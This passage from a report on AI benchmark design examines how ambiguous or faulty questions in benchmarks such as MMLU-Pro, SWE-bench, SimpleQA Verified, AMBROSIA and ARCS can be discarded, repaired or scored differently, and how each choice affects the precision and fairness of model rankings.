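They found a more direct example of new ambiguity in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose builders used language models to write additional wrong choices. According to the same kind of automatic judge, 10% of MMLU items and 22% of MMLU-Pro items have a "wrong" choice that is actually correct. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but a model-written wrong choice, "does not change", means the same thing, so a model that knows the answer has to guess which one earns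 the point.

The increase doesn't prove that language models write worse choices than people do. An MMLU item has three wrong choices, while an MMLU-Pro item can have nine, so there are more chances for a mistake. If three choices produce a 10% risk, nine choices of the same quality produce a risk of 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 27%, assuming that mistakes are independent, and the observed 22% is lower than that. The comparison isn't exact, because MMLU-Pro also includes questions that aren't in MMLU. Any added choice could be a second right answer, so a builder has good reason to check each one against the key.

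Average accuracy across ten models was 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro added answer choices to make the test harder, but part of the drop may come from models choosing correct answers that aren't in the answer key.

Human reviewers can catch problems that automatic judges miss, though they don't always agree that a rewrite is an improvement. Moore and Diana describe a study of 36 questions in which ten outside evaluators found no significant overall difference between the original and revised versions. Four of the study's authors, who had first calibrated their ratings, preferred the revised versions. Moore and Diana recommend that reviewers judge the versions without knowing which is the rewrite, and that they check for new defects as well as the one the rewrite was meant to fix.

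### Checking whether the new version is harder

Even a faultless rewrite may be harder or easier than the original because of its wording. Comparing a model's scores on the two versions doesn't isolate this effect, because the model may do better on the original from having seen it during training. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) describe a way to separate the two effects. They wanted to detect memorized questions, but part of their method is also useful for repairing ambiguous ones.

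They sampled 200 grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 200 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. A language model drafted two new versions of each item. The new arithmetic problems had different names and sentences but the same numbers, and the new science questions kept the original answer choices. A script checked that the numbers, answers and choices hadn't changed.

The two researchers also read the versions that seemed most likely to be faulty. They found only one defect, an ungrammatical science question. They didn't read every version, and they didn't finish reading until after they had the results.

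For each item, they calculated the gap

*D* = score on the original − average score on the two new versions.

If a model answers the original and one of the new versions correctly, *D* is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The average gap over a benchmark, Δ, has two parts:

Δ = *τ* + *b*.

Here *τ* is the model's advantage from having seen the original, and *b* is the difference that rewording alone would make. To estimate *b*, Opoku and Banahene wrote a control set of 60 arithmetic problems and 40 science questions, then made two new versions of each under the same rules. The control questions had never been public, so no model could have seen them, and any consistent gap on them should come from the rewording.

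Opoku and Banahene tested five models on both subjects. In nine of the ten comparisons, the control gap was within 3.3 percentage points of zero. In the tenth, the model did 8.8 points better on the new versions. Rewording therefore seems to have made little difference, but the control set was too small to be sure, with margins of error ranging from about 5 to 12 points. They recommend a control set at least as large as the sample of benchmark items.

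The result also depended on how the models answered. The first test on the science questions compared the probabilities a model assigned to the choices. When the models wrote the letter of their choice instead, two of the five scored 8.8 points lower on the reworded control questions, and the margins of error excluded zero. Rewording can lower scores even more on other benchmarks. Opoku and Banahene cite work by Xiao and Cheng on HellaSwag, a benchmark about completing everyday descriptions. In that work, models that hadn't trained on the test scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased items.

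The control set helps only if rewording affects its questions about as much as it affects the benchmark's. Opoku and Banahene state this assumption. Their main analysis allows the two effects to differ by up to two percentage points, and they also report results for larger differences.

When a builder clarifies an ambiguous question, scores should rise because the ambiguity is gone, so comparing the original and new versions doesn't show whether the question also became easier in other ways. The builder could still use the control set, adding the same kinds of conditions, such as a year or a request for an ID, to questions that are already clear and testing models on both versions. If scores rise on these questions, the added words probably hint at the answer. If scores fall, the longer wording probably makes the questions harder to understand.

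### Vague tasks in coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks have tried both discarding and rewriting. In SWE-bench, a model receives a report of a problem in a real software project and changes the code, which is then checked by hidden tests. A vague report may allow several reasonable solutions when the tests accept only one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that experts reviewed 1,699 tasks for SWE-bench Verified and kept 500, after filtering out underspecified tasks and those with other defects. A later audit of 138 tasks that a model often failed still found that 18.8% had tests for functions that the description didn't mention. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) instead expanded the descriptions with lists of requirements and the names that the tests expect. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise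 in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. That estimate includes tests that are too strict or too lenient, so the share with unclear descriptions must be smaller. OpenAI's AI-assisted review found overly lenient tests in 4.1% of all the tasks, and its human engineers found them in 9.4%. Some descriptions are clear but wrong. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asks for one space but the hidden test expects two. Other descriptions reveal too much. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 tasks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the added requirements often describe details of the reference solution that no test checks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) counts solution details copied into the instructions as a defect. It repaired some tasks and discarded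 others, keeping 642 of the 731.

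## What is lost when a question is discarded?

Discarding a faulty question is quick and can't add a new fault to the wording, but a shorter benchmark measures less precisely. The remaining questions may not cover the same subjects, and they no longer show how models handle unclear questions.

### Precision

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its builder could have asked, and a different sample would give a model a slightly different score. The standard error estimates this variation. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, it is

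√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

HLE-Verified puts 689 of 2,500 questions in its uncertain set. Discarding them would leave 1,811. For a model with 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point on the full set and 1.2 points on the smaller one.

Discarding questions matters mainly when two models have close scores. Suppose one model leads by two percentage points, and exactly one of the two is right on a fifth of the questions. The lead is 2.2 standard errors with all 2,500 questions but only 1.9 if 1,811 remain. Researchers usually want about two standard errors before they call a difference reliable, so the same lead no longer qualifies.

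That comparison assumes that the dropped questions were as informative as the rest. If a model's point depends on which of two right answers it happens to give, the question only adds noise, and dropping it helps. Suppose a builder drops a share *f* of the questions, of which a share *g* were sound and the others carried no information. Keeping all the questions shrinks the expected gap between two models to 1 − *f* + *fg* of its size on sound questions. Dropping them restores the gap but multiplies the standard error by 1/√(1 − *f*). Dropping therefore separates the models better only if

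1 − *f* + *fg* < √(1 − *f*).

When *f* is 0.276, as in HLE-Verified, *g* has to be below about 46%. A builder who removes 27.6% of a benchmark can therefore be wrong about nearly half of the removed questions without reducing precision.

### Coverage

Faulty questions tend to cluster, so discarding them can change the mix of questions in a benchmark. In HLE, doubtful questions were much more common in physics, engineering and the humanities than in mathematics, so dropping them all gives mathematics more weight. A filter for possible ties can also remove most questions about the highest or largest of something.

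Filters for other faults can also remove a larger share of questions in some subjects than in others. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a filter that removes legal multiple-choice questions if a model can often guess the answer from the choices alone. The filter kept 74.3% of the questions on administrative law but 63.2% of those on criminal law.

Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, looked for wrong answer keys in MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about pictures. They flagged a question if every readable answer from three models was the same and differed from the key. This rule flagged 14.4% of the questions about fine visual detail, but only 4.4% to 6.8% of those in mathematics and reasoning. They treat the flagged questions as candidates for human review. A benchmark builder who deleted them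 without review would weaken the part of the test that depends most on seeing the picture.

Builders can check for such shifts. *STaD* (2026) sorted the questions in three benchmarks into 40 topic clusters and compared each cluster's share before and after filtering. The correlations were all above 0.67, which the paper presents as evidence that the filter was unbiased. That conclusion seems too strong, because a correlation of 0.67 allows large changes in individual topics. In Math-Hard, one of the three benchmarks, the filter removed 551 of 1,324 questions, and a model's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 46.4%. The removed questions may have been noisier, as the paper suggests, but they may also have been harder.

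Weighting can restore some of the balance. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, group questions by subject and difficulty and weight each remaining question by the group's original size divided by its new size. If a group of 100 history questions shrinks to 60, each remaining question counts 1.67 times. This assumes that the remaining questions resemble the discarded ones, and it can't help a group with no questions left.

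### SimpleQA Verified, stage by stage

Builders also discard questions for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. *SimpleQA Verified*, by researchers at Google, cuts SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 in stages and reports Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after each one. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Unlike the F1 for NQ-open, it doesn't measure shared words. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts nearly every question, so its F1 is close to its accuracy.

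| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Respect web publishers' restrictions | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Reconcile sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
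| Reconcile sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Add acceptable ranges to numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The first five cuts removed 3,108 questions for reasons other than ambiguity. Some of these cuts probably improved coverage. For example, SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, and a benchmark loses little if most of those are removed.

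The researchers removed ambiguous questions in the two stages that reconciled conflicting sources. They compared the answer key with the original source pages and with answers from models that could search the web. They removed questions with non-numeric answers if they were clearly ambiguous or their sources gave different answers, and numeric questions if their sources didn't agree with the key to within 5%. Together the two stages removed 145 questions, and F1 rose from 54.0% to 56.5%.

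Discarding questions accounts for only part of the 2.5-point rise. At the non-numeric stage, the researchers also corrected answers and source links "where possible", but they don't report how many. At the numeric stage, they only deleted questions. The researchers then added acceptable ranges, which contributed another 1.9 points without removing any questions.

If F1 is treated as accuracy and the corrections are ignored, Gemini 2.5 Pro had about 658 correct answers before the two stages and 606 after them. It had therefore matched the key on about 52 of the 145 removed questions, or 36%, compared with 56% of those that stayed. Deleting 145 questions at random would typically have moved its score by only half a point, so the reconciliation clearly removed questions on which the model tended to lose points. Some of the 52 questions it had matched may have been sound, and others may have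 been lucky matches.

In the last stage, the researchers removed 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, because cleaning had made the benchmark easier and they wanted to leave room for improvement. This reversed most of the increase in score from cleaning, so anyone who compares only the first and last scores, 55.1% and 55.6%, would conclude that cleaning had hardly mattered. The standard error also doubled, from about 0.8 to 1.6 points.

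### Rankings after a filter

Balepur and colleagues tested whether discarding flawed questions changes which models rank highest. They ran ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, using up to 1,000 questions from each. Then they removed every question that broke at least two of their 19 writing rules and ranked the models again. As a control, they averaged results over 100 random subsets with the same number of questions.

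The table gives accuracy, with rank in parentheses, for the six models that moved. The other four kept their places throughout.

| Model | All questions | Filtered | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1) | 95.8% (2) | 91.6% (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.4% (2) | 93.7% (4) | 90.8% (3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3) | 96.1% (1) | 90.9% (2) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4) | 95.3% (3) | 89.9% (4) |
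| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% (5) | 91.9% (6) | 87.2% (5) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.5% (6) | 92.7% (5) | 86.8% (6) |

Models moved by up to two places in the ranking. The rank correlation with the original order, where 1 means no change, was 0.927 after filtering and 0.986 for the random subsets. A permutation test confirmed that random removal doesn't explain the difference. Filtering out questions that appeared online, or that models could guess from the choices, left the order unchanged.

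Many of the writing rules concern faults other than ambiguity, so these shifts can't be attributed to ambiguity. Every sampled HellaSwag question broke at least two rules, so the filter removed that benchmark entirely, and the filtered test covers less than the original. These six models also scored higher on the random subsets than on the full set, presumably because the subsets took the same number of questions from each benchmark as the filter left. If so, comparing the filtered test with the random subsets accounts for the changed mix of benchmarks but not for changes within each one.

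Moore and Diana similarly object that the filtered questions may differ from the rest in content and difficulty, and that a control of equal size doesn't show what correcting those questions would have done. They recommend repairing questions, keeping the same coverage, and testing every model on both versions.

Close rankings can change even if a filter preserves the mix of subjects and difficulty. Zheng and Yang kept the half of each benchmark on which models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, behaved most alike after adjusting for ability. Among pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places in four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% when the retained questions were random. In the fifth, the filter caused no more swaps than random selection. Among all pairs from different families,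 at most 4.2% swapped. Zheng and Yang did not select questions for ambiguity, but their results show how much a small lead can depend on which questions a benchmark builder keeps.

### The Jais 3 audit

In *Jais 3* (2026), the Jais Team describes a larger audit, in which it cleaned 15 sets of benchmark questions before testing its Arabic language models. It first collected every question that at least one of several strong models had failed. Three other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then reviewed each question with its answer key. The team removed a question only if all three found a fault that prevented reliable answering or scoring, but the faults could differ. Arabic speakers reviewed a random sample of the removed questions.

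The audit removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3%. For about half of these, at least two of the three reviewers attributed the problem to a wrong answer key. Several correct choices accounted for 12% of removals and missing context for 7%, so the problems this report covers were a minority overall. They were more prominent in some benchmarks. In ArabCulture, which tests cultural common sense, the most common fault was an ambiguous or underspecified question.

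The removal rate ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% for MedAraBench, a medical benchmark that lost 896 of its 4,927 questions. Average scores rose by 9.26 points on MedAraBench and by between one and just over three points on the other benchmarks that lost at least 20 questions, but rankings hardly changed.

If a builder removes a share *f* of the questions, a model's score rises by *f* times the difference between its accuracy on the kept and removed questions. Models gained an average of 9.26 points on MedAraBench, so their accuracy was about 51 points lower on the removed questions than on the kept ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 14.27 points, which implies a difference of about 78 points, so it matched the key on at most 22% of the removed questions. Stronger models gained more, as expected if many keys were wrong. The reviewers attributed 52% of the removals to the key, 27% to the choices and 21%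 to the question itself, so clearer wording can't explain most of the rise.

Some of the discarded questions could easily have been fixed. A question in an Arabic translation of GSM8K asks how many letters a child writes when she copies out the alphabet several times. The answer key gives 130, which assumes the 26 letters of the English alphabet, but the Arabic alphabet has 28, which makes the answer 140. Adding the word "English" would have removed the ambiguity.

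### When a model decides what to drop

Suppose a benchmark has 100 sound questions and three models each answer 80 correctly. The builder filters the benchmark with model A, dropping every question where A's answer differs from the key. Model B is closely related to A and shares 15 of its 20 mistakes. Model C is unrelated to A and shares four, the number expected by chance.

| Model | Before | After dropping A's 20 mistakes |
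|---|---|---|
| A, the filter | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |
| B, its relative | 80 of 100 (80%) | 75 of 80 (94%) |
| C, unrelated | 80 of 100 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |

The three models were equally good and every dropped question was sound, yet A ranks first and C last on the filtered benchmark. Reflection AI's filter for Beam also relies on a model's judgement of the answer key, so it carries the same risk.

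Requiring several models to agree only partly reduces this bias, because models can make the same mistakes. Degtiarev and colleagues found that when two of their models were both wrong about a picture, they chose the same wrong answer 64% to 74% of the time, compared with the 26% to 27% expected by chance. Some of these shared answers may be correct and the answer key wrong, so the figures probably overstate how often the models err together.

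The Jais audit offers a rough check, because two of its three reviewers were also among the models it scored. On MedAraBench, these two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, gained 14.3 and 14.0 points. Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3-Ultra, which were not reviewers, gained 14.0 and 13.9, so acting as a reviewer seems to have brought little or no benefit. The comparison would miss a bias that favours all strong models equally, which could arise if they share the same misconceptions.

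*AutoCodeBench* (2025) also found that the benefit doesn't depend only on model family. It used DeepSeek-R1 to review programming problems and tracked scores at each stage. The review raised DeepSeek-R1's own score, but it also helped o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same company as the reviewer.

Keeping the questions that a model fails creates the opposite bias. SimpleQA Verified did this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. F1 was lower than on the original SimpleQA by 3.5 points for GPT-4o, 4.0 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 was slightly higher, so a model related to one used for selection doesn't always score lower.

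*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language benchmark, tests for this bias by recalculating scores on questions chosen without the help of a given model family. For OpenAI and Google models, the differences were too small to matter. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which deliberately included many examples where Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the human label, warns readers to treat Claude's scores with caution.

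The simplest protection is to have people confirm each fault without seeing which models failed the question. In the example with models A, B and C, careful reviewers would have kept all 100 questions. A builder can also use different models to select the questions than the ones the benchmark ranks. Zheng and Yang split their models into two halves by publisher, used one half to select questions and scored the other half on them, then swapped the halves.

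### Disagreement as information

People often ask unclear questions, as the searches in NQ-open show. A benchmark with no ambiguous questions can't be used to test whether a model notices a second reading or silently picks one. Tang and colleagues needed ambiguous questions with complete lists of answers to test this, and they couldn't have gotten them from a benchmark whose builder had deleted every ambiguous question.

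Some researchers argue that disagreement among annotators is worth keeping for its own sake. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, summarises their case. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity rather than careless work. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, which should have resolved it if it were only noise. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) adds that low agreement doesn't prove that the data are poor, because it may be a sign of vague instructions.

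Discarding disputed items can also make a test look too easy. *When LLMs Disagree* (2025) cites a study of offensive language by Leonardelli and colleagues, in which classifiers scored higher on examples that annotators agreed about. In some datasets, discarding every disputed item would leave little. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports that annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of the responses in MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations. Among the methods it compared for combining their ratings, majority voting gave the least stable rankings when some annotators were left out.

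The argument for discarding the question is that a single-answer test can't take disagreement among annotators into account. If six out of ten annotators chose the key, a model that gave the other four's answer is still marked wrong.

For factual questions, the share of annotators who give an answer doesn't measure whether it is true. If seven people name Barshim as the high jump winner and three name Tamberi, both answers are fully correct, and the split may only reflect which name people found first. If three in ten say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that answer is still wrong. The case for preserving disagreement is much stronger for judgements such as whether a remark is offensive, where the annotators' views are part of what the test measures.

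Balepur and colleagues answer a similar objection, that flawed questions resemble what real users type. They argue that builders who want to test how models cope with such questions should add them systematically and label them, ideally as a separate task. That seems right for ambiguity too. When an ambiguous question is hidden among clear ones, a model gets credit if it happens to choose the answer key's reading, whether or not it notices the ambiguity.

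A benchmark builder can remove a question from scoring without discarding it. The Jais Team published the questions it removed, along with each reviewer's verdict, reasons and suggested fix. For five benchmarks with restricted or unclear licences, it withheld the questions and answer choices but released the question identifiers, answer keys and verdicts, so anyone with access to the originals can still try to repair them.

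## Can an ambiguous question be kept and scored differently?

A benchmark builder can keep the wording of an ambiguous question and change which responses earn credit. The rule can accept any correct answer, require all of them, let the model ask what the question means, or set the answer key by a vote among annotators. These rules test different abilities, and a model can exploit each in a different way.

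### Accepting any listed answer

The simplest rule is to store several gold answers and give full credit for any one of them. For the high jump question, either "Barshim" or "Tamberi" would earn the point. A perfect model could then score 100%, because it wouldn't have to guess which winner the answer key lists.

Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, use this rule in a benchmark built from Japan's licensing exams for 11 health professions. The health ministry officially accepted alternative answers to 95 of the benchmark's 12,484 scored questions (0.8%). On some of these, either option 1 or option 4 is correct. On others, candidates had to choose two options, and the ministry accepted either 2 and 4 or 3 and 4. A response has to match one of the alternatives exactly, so a model that answers "1 and 4" when either alone is correct gets no credit. This blocks the most obvious exploit,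 naming every plausible option.

Xun and colleagues excluded another 93 questions from scoring because the ministry had withdrawn the question after the exam, ruled that several answers were acceptable without settling on an official key, or left the answer unresolved. They don't report how many questions fall into each group. The second group sounds much like the 95 questions they did score, but the ministry presumably published a usable list of alternatives only for those 95. The 93 questions remain in the released data with an empty answer field, much as HLE-Verified keeps its uncertain set.

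Accepting more answers helps a model that guesses. On a question with five options, accepting two raises the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to 40%. In JMed48k this hardly matters, since a model that guessed on all 95 questions would gain about 19 points out of 12,484.

The rule also makes questions easier for models that don't guess. Suppose a question has two correct answers and a model has learned each with probability 0.5, independently. It earns the point with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, compared with 0.5 if the builder had clarified the question. When the answers come from different readings, a model that has learned the answer to only one reading can earn the point without detecting the other. If the question has only a few possible answers, the rule may leave nothing to test. For example, a builder who accepts both "fruit" and "vegetable" for the red bell pepper would mark nearly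 every response correct.

### Two defensible answers in an exam

Exam authorities often discover a second defensible answer after candidates have sat the paper, when it's too late to reword the question. They can accept both answers, give everyone the mark, or delete the question. Suppose an exam has 100 questions, one of them flawed, and three candidates each answered 80 of the other 99 correctly:

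| Treatment | Gave the key's answer | Gave the other defensible answer | Gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the key alone | 81/100 | 80/100 | 80/100 |
| Accept both answers | 81/100 | 81/100 | 80/100 |
| Credit everyone | 81/100 | 81/100 | 81/100 |
| Delete the question | 80/99 | 80/99 | 80/99 |

Accepting both answers is the only method that gives the first two candidates equal credit and still puts them ahead of the third. Crediting everyone produces the same ranking as deleting the question, but the percentages differ slightly (81% and 80.8%), which could matter for a candidate close to a fixed pass mark.

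Accepting a second answer is fair only if that answer is correct. About 2.4 million people took India's medical entrance exam, NEET-UG, in May 2024, and 67 got perfect scores, compared with two to four in earlier years. Of the 67, 44 had perfect scores only because of how one physics question was marked. They had chosen an answer based on an error in an older edition of the standard school textbook, and the National Testing Agency gave them the marks after about 13,000 candidates challenged the answer key. In July the Supreme Court asked the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi to report on the question, then ruled that only one answer was correct. The revised results had 17 perfect scores.

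The ruling on the physics question accounts for 44 of the 50 lost perfect scores. The other six match the number of top scorers whose extra marks for lost exam time the agency later withdrew.

A benchmark builder can make the same mistake by adding an alternative answer that a source supports without checking whether the source is right. The physics question had only one correct answer, so accepting a second one introduced an error into a correct answer key.

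### Requiring every answer

A stricter rule gives full credit only for the complete set of correct answers. Let *G* be the set of gold answers and *P* the set that the model gives. Then

precision = |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*P*|,

recall = |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the model found. Exact match, in this setting, gives a point only if the two sets are identical. For the high jump question, *G* contains Barshim and Tamberi:

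| Response | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barshim | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Barshim, Tamberi | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Barshim, Tamberi, Nedasekau | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

F1 encourages guessing because it scores a response with both winners and one wrong name higher than a response with one winner and no mistakes. Suppose two athletes won, and a model can reliably name only Barshim. Giving his name alone scores 0.67. Adding a guess scores 1 if the guess is right and 0.5 if it's wrong, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

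Min and colleagues reduce this incentive in AmbigQA by asking for a rewritten question with each answer. A prediction earns credit only if its answer is on the gold list, and that credit is multiplied by the similarity between the model's rewrite and the human one. One version of the metric scores only the answers by always setting the similarity to 1. Another compares only the words that each rewrite adds to or removes from the original question. For "Who made the play The Crucible?", the human rewrite changes "made" to "wrote". A model that instead adds "in 2012" gets a similarity of zero under this second version, although the two rewrites share most of their words.

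The second version can penalize a model that gives the right answers but matches them to the wrong readings. Suppose a model gives Scarlett Johansson for the 1967 *Jungle Book* and Sterling Holloway for the 2016 one. It scores 1 on the answers alone, but 0 on the second version if the years are the only words the rewrites add.

As printed, AmbigQA's formula adds up the credit for all the model's predictions without checking that they match different gold answers. If the gold answers are Michael Jordan and somebody else, a model that answers "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan" would get full precision and full recall when only the answers are scored. The task requires distinct answers, so a scoring program should merge such duplicates first.

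### Finding every reading

*AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) applies the same idea to database questions. "What activities does each gym offer?" can mean a separate list for each gym or only the activities that all the gyms share. The benchmark has 1,277 ambiguous questions, each with two or three reference queries that return different results. Its strictest measure, AllFound, is the share of questions for which a model produces a correct query for every reading.

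In 2024 the best model, Llama 3 70B, found 30.7% of the reference queries for ambiguous questions, and it found every reference query for 1.9% of those questions (the AllFound score). It had been told that questions might be ambiguous and asked to write a query for each interpretation. It usually settled on one interpretation, and for questions like the gym example, this was the separate list for each gym more than 80% of the time.

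AllFound does not penalize extra answers, so a model can raise its score by writing many queries. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares two newer systems on 440 AMBROSIA questions, 309 of them unambiguous. IntentRL, which was trained on AMBROSIA by reinforcement learning, always writes five queries. AIR, which Yin and colleagues built, looks for a competing interpretation and keeps it only if its query returns a different result.

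| Measure | IntentRL | AIR |
|---|---|---|
| Different results per question | 2.99 | 1.76 |
| AllFound | 82.3% | 75.8% |
| F1 | 0.786 | 0.729 |
| All readings found and nothing extra | 20.2% | 49.1% |

IntentRL leads on AllFound and F1 but falls far behind when extra results count as a failure. It found every reading for 362 questions, but on 273 of those it also returned something that wasn't on the list. F1 should penalize this through precision, but the version here gives partial credit when a wrong result overlaps with a right one. Yin and colleagues chose the strict measure, on which their own system wins. Still, someone who asks a clear question and gets three different results would probably agree that extra results should count as a failure. These AllFound scores include the unambiguous questions, so they aren't comparable with the 1.9% from 2024.

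The strict measure is reliable only if the list of readings is right. One AMBROSIA question asks for lobbies or terraces that "can accommodate 500 people". The reference query matches only a capacity of exactly 500, so AIR got no credit for the reading "500 or more", which is surely what most people would mean.

### Long lists of answers

Exact match is even harsher when the list is long. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) generated the 3,600 questions in *DEEPAMBIGQA* from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Half of the questions contain a name that several things share. In "Which films were directed by one of the cast members of City of God?", the title could refer to a film from 2002 or one from 2011. A program follows the same steps for each film and finds two answers for the first and four for the second. The model has to give all six and group them by film.

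An ambiguous question in this benchmark has 10.3 correct answers on average, spread over 3.3 readings. These are the results for GPT-5, the strongest of the ten models that Ji and colleagues tested:

| Questions | Precision | Recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Ambiguous | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Nearly everything GPT-5 listed was correct, but it missed about half of the answers to ambiguous questions. Its recall was 0.71 on unambiguous questions and 0.48 on ambiguous ones, but the two halves of the benchmark contain different questions, so ambiguity may not explain the whole gap. There is more direct evidence from a second test, in which Ji and colleagues had the model work out the possible meanings before searching. GPT-5's recall rose by 0.13 on ambiguous questions and by less on unambiguous ones.

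The low exact-match scores are weaker evidence about ambiguity, because finding all ten answers is hard even when the question is clear. If a model has a 90% chance of finding each answer, independently of the others, it has only a 35% chance of finding all ten.

A key with more answers is also more likely to contain a mistake. In a sample of 90 unambiguous questions, people judged 91.6% of the listed answers correct. If the errors were independent, only about 45% of keys with nine answers would be free of them, and a perfect model would fail on the rest. Errors probably cluster in certain questions, so the true share is likely higher, but a perfect model would still score well below 1.

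### Letting the model ask

In ordinary conversation, somebody who hears an ambiguous question can ask what it means. Two text-to-SQL benchmarks allow this by having a second language model play the user. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARCS*, give the example "How many GitHub issues are opened in 2025?", which may or may not include old issues that somebody reopened that year. The test works like this:

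1. The builder stores the question, the intended reading of each unclear phrase, and the reference query for that combination of readings.
2. The tested model sees the question and the database, and can ask the simulated user about anything that is unclear.
3. The simulated user answers according to the intended reading, for example "Count only new issues."
4. The model writes its query, and a program compares the result with that of the reference query.

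The item again has a single gold answer, and the model gets no credit for the clarifying question itself. Asking helps because the reply supplies a condition that the model would otherwise have to guess. ARCS picks the intended reading at random from the valid ones, so always choosing the most natural reading doesn't help. With three unclear phrases that each have two readings, a model that never asks has a one-in-eight chance of guessing the right combination.

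In *BIRD-INTERACT*, Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025) made clear questions ambiguous by replacing exact conditions with vague phrases such as "elderly people", or by removing a definition from the documents that the model can consult. Their annotators checked that each question was unsolvable without the missing information and solvable with it.

The simulated user can reveal too much. Hu and colleagues first gave it all the intended readings at once, and found that it often revealed ones the model hadn't asked about. A model could exploit this by asking one vague question and collecting every condition. Both benchmarks therefore have the simulated user work in two stages. In BIRD-Interact, it first sorts the model's question into one of three classes, then writes its reply. It gives the stored clarification if the question is about a known ambiguity, answers other reasonable questions using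 the relevant part of the reference query, and refuses requests for the solution.

A model could also ask about everything. BIRD-Interact limits the number of questions to the number of known ambiguities plus a few extra, to represent the user's patience. ARCS sets no limit in its main test, but reports an estimate of the user's effort alongside accuracy. In a separate comparison, the model o4-mini solved 43.7% of the ARCS tasks when it could ask any number of questions and 31.5% when it could ask only one.

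ARCS has one exception that lets a model succeed without asking. It accepts results with extra columns, so a model that is unsure whether "revenue" means gross or net can return both. Hu and colleagues allow this deliberately, because a user could read the right figure from the table. This is reasonable for the user, but a correct result doesn't prove that the model found out what the user wanted.

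### A different ability

A model that writes excellent queries can still do badly at noticing what it hasn't been told. ARCS measures the two abilities separately, as well as together:

| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Correct queries when given the intended readings | 67.5% | 74.6% |
| Tasks in which the model found every ambiguity and its readings | 59.2% | 40.8% |
| Correct queries when the model has to ask | 57.9% | 51.8% |

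GPT-6 Sol is the newer model and writes better queries from a clear request, but GPT-5 scores higher when the request is unclear. The paper gives the number of tasks as both 311 and 331, and the percentages fit 311. With that many tasks, the six-point gap in the last row could be due to chance, but the 18-point gap in finding ambiguities is much too large for that.

GPT-5 may have gained its lead partly by listing ambiguities indiscriminately. Whenever it listed all the real ambiguities, it also listed at least one that the annotators hadn't marked. GPT-6 Sol produced exactly the right list in 9.3% of tasks. ARCS counts unnecessary questions as user effort and doesn't lower a model's accuracy for them.

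Scores on BIRD-Interact are even lower, but they measure the ability to ask clarifying questions less directly. GPT-5 completed 8.67% of its 600 tasks when it had to follow a fixed conversation and 17.00% when it could decide for itself what to do next. A model can ask the right questions and still fail, because each task also includes a follow-up request, some tasks involve changing the database, and failure on the first part ends the attempt.

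Neither benchmark's method suits ties. If a model asked which of the two high jump champions the user meant, the user would have nothing to add, because both won. ARCS's instructions state once, for all questions, whether to return tied rows, so the model doesn't need to ask each time.

### Letting annotators vote

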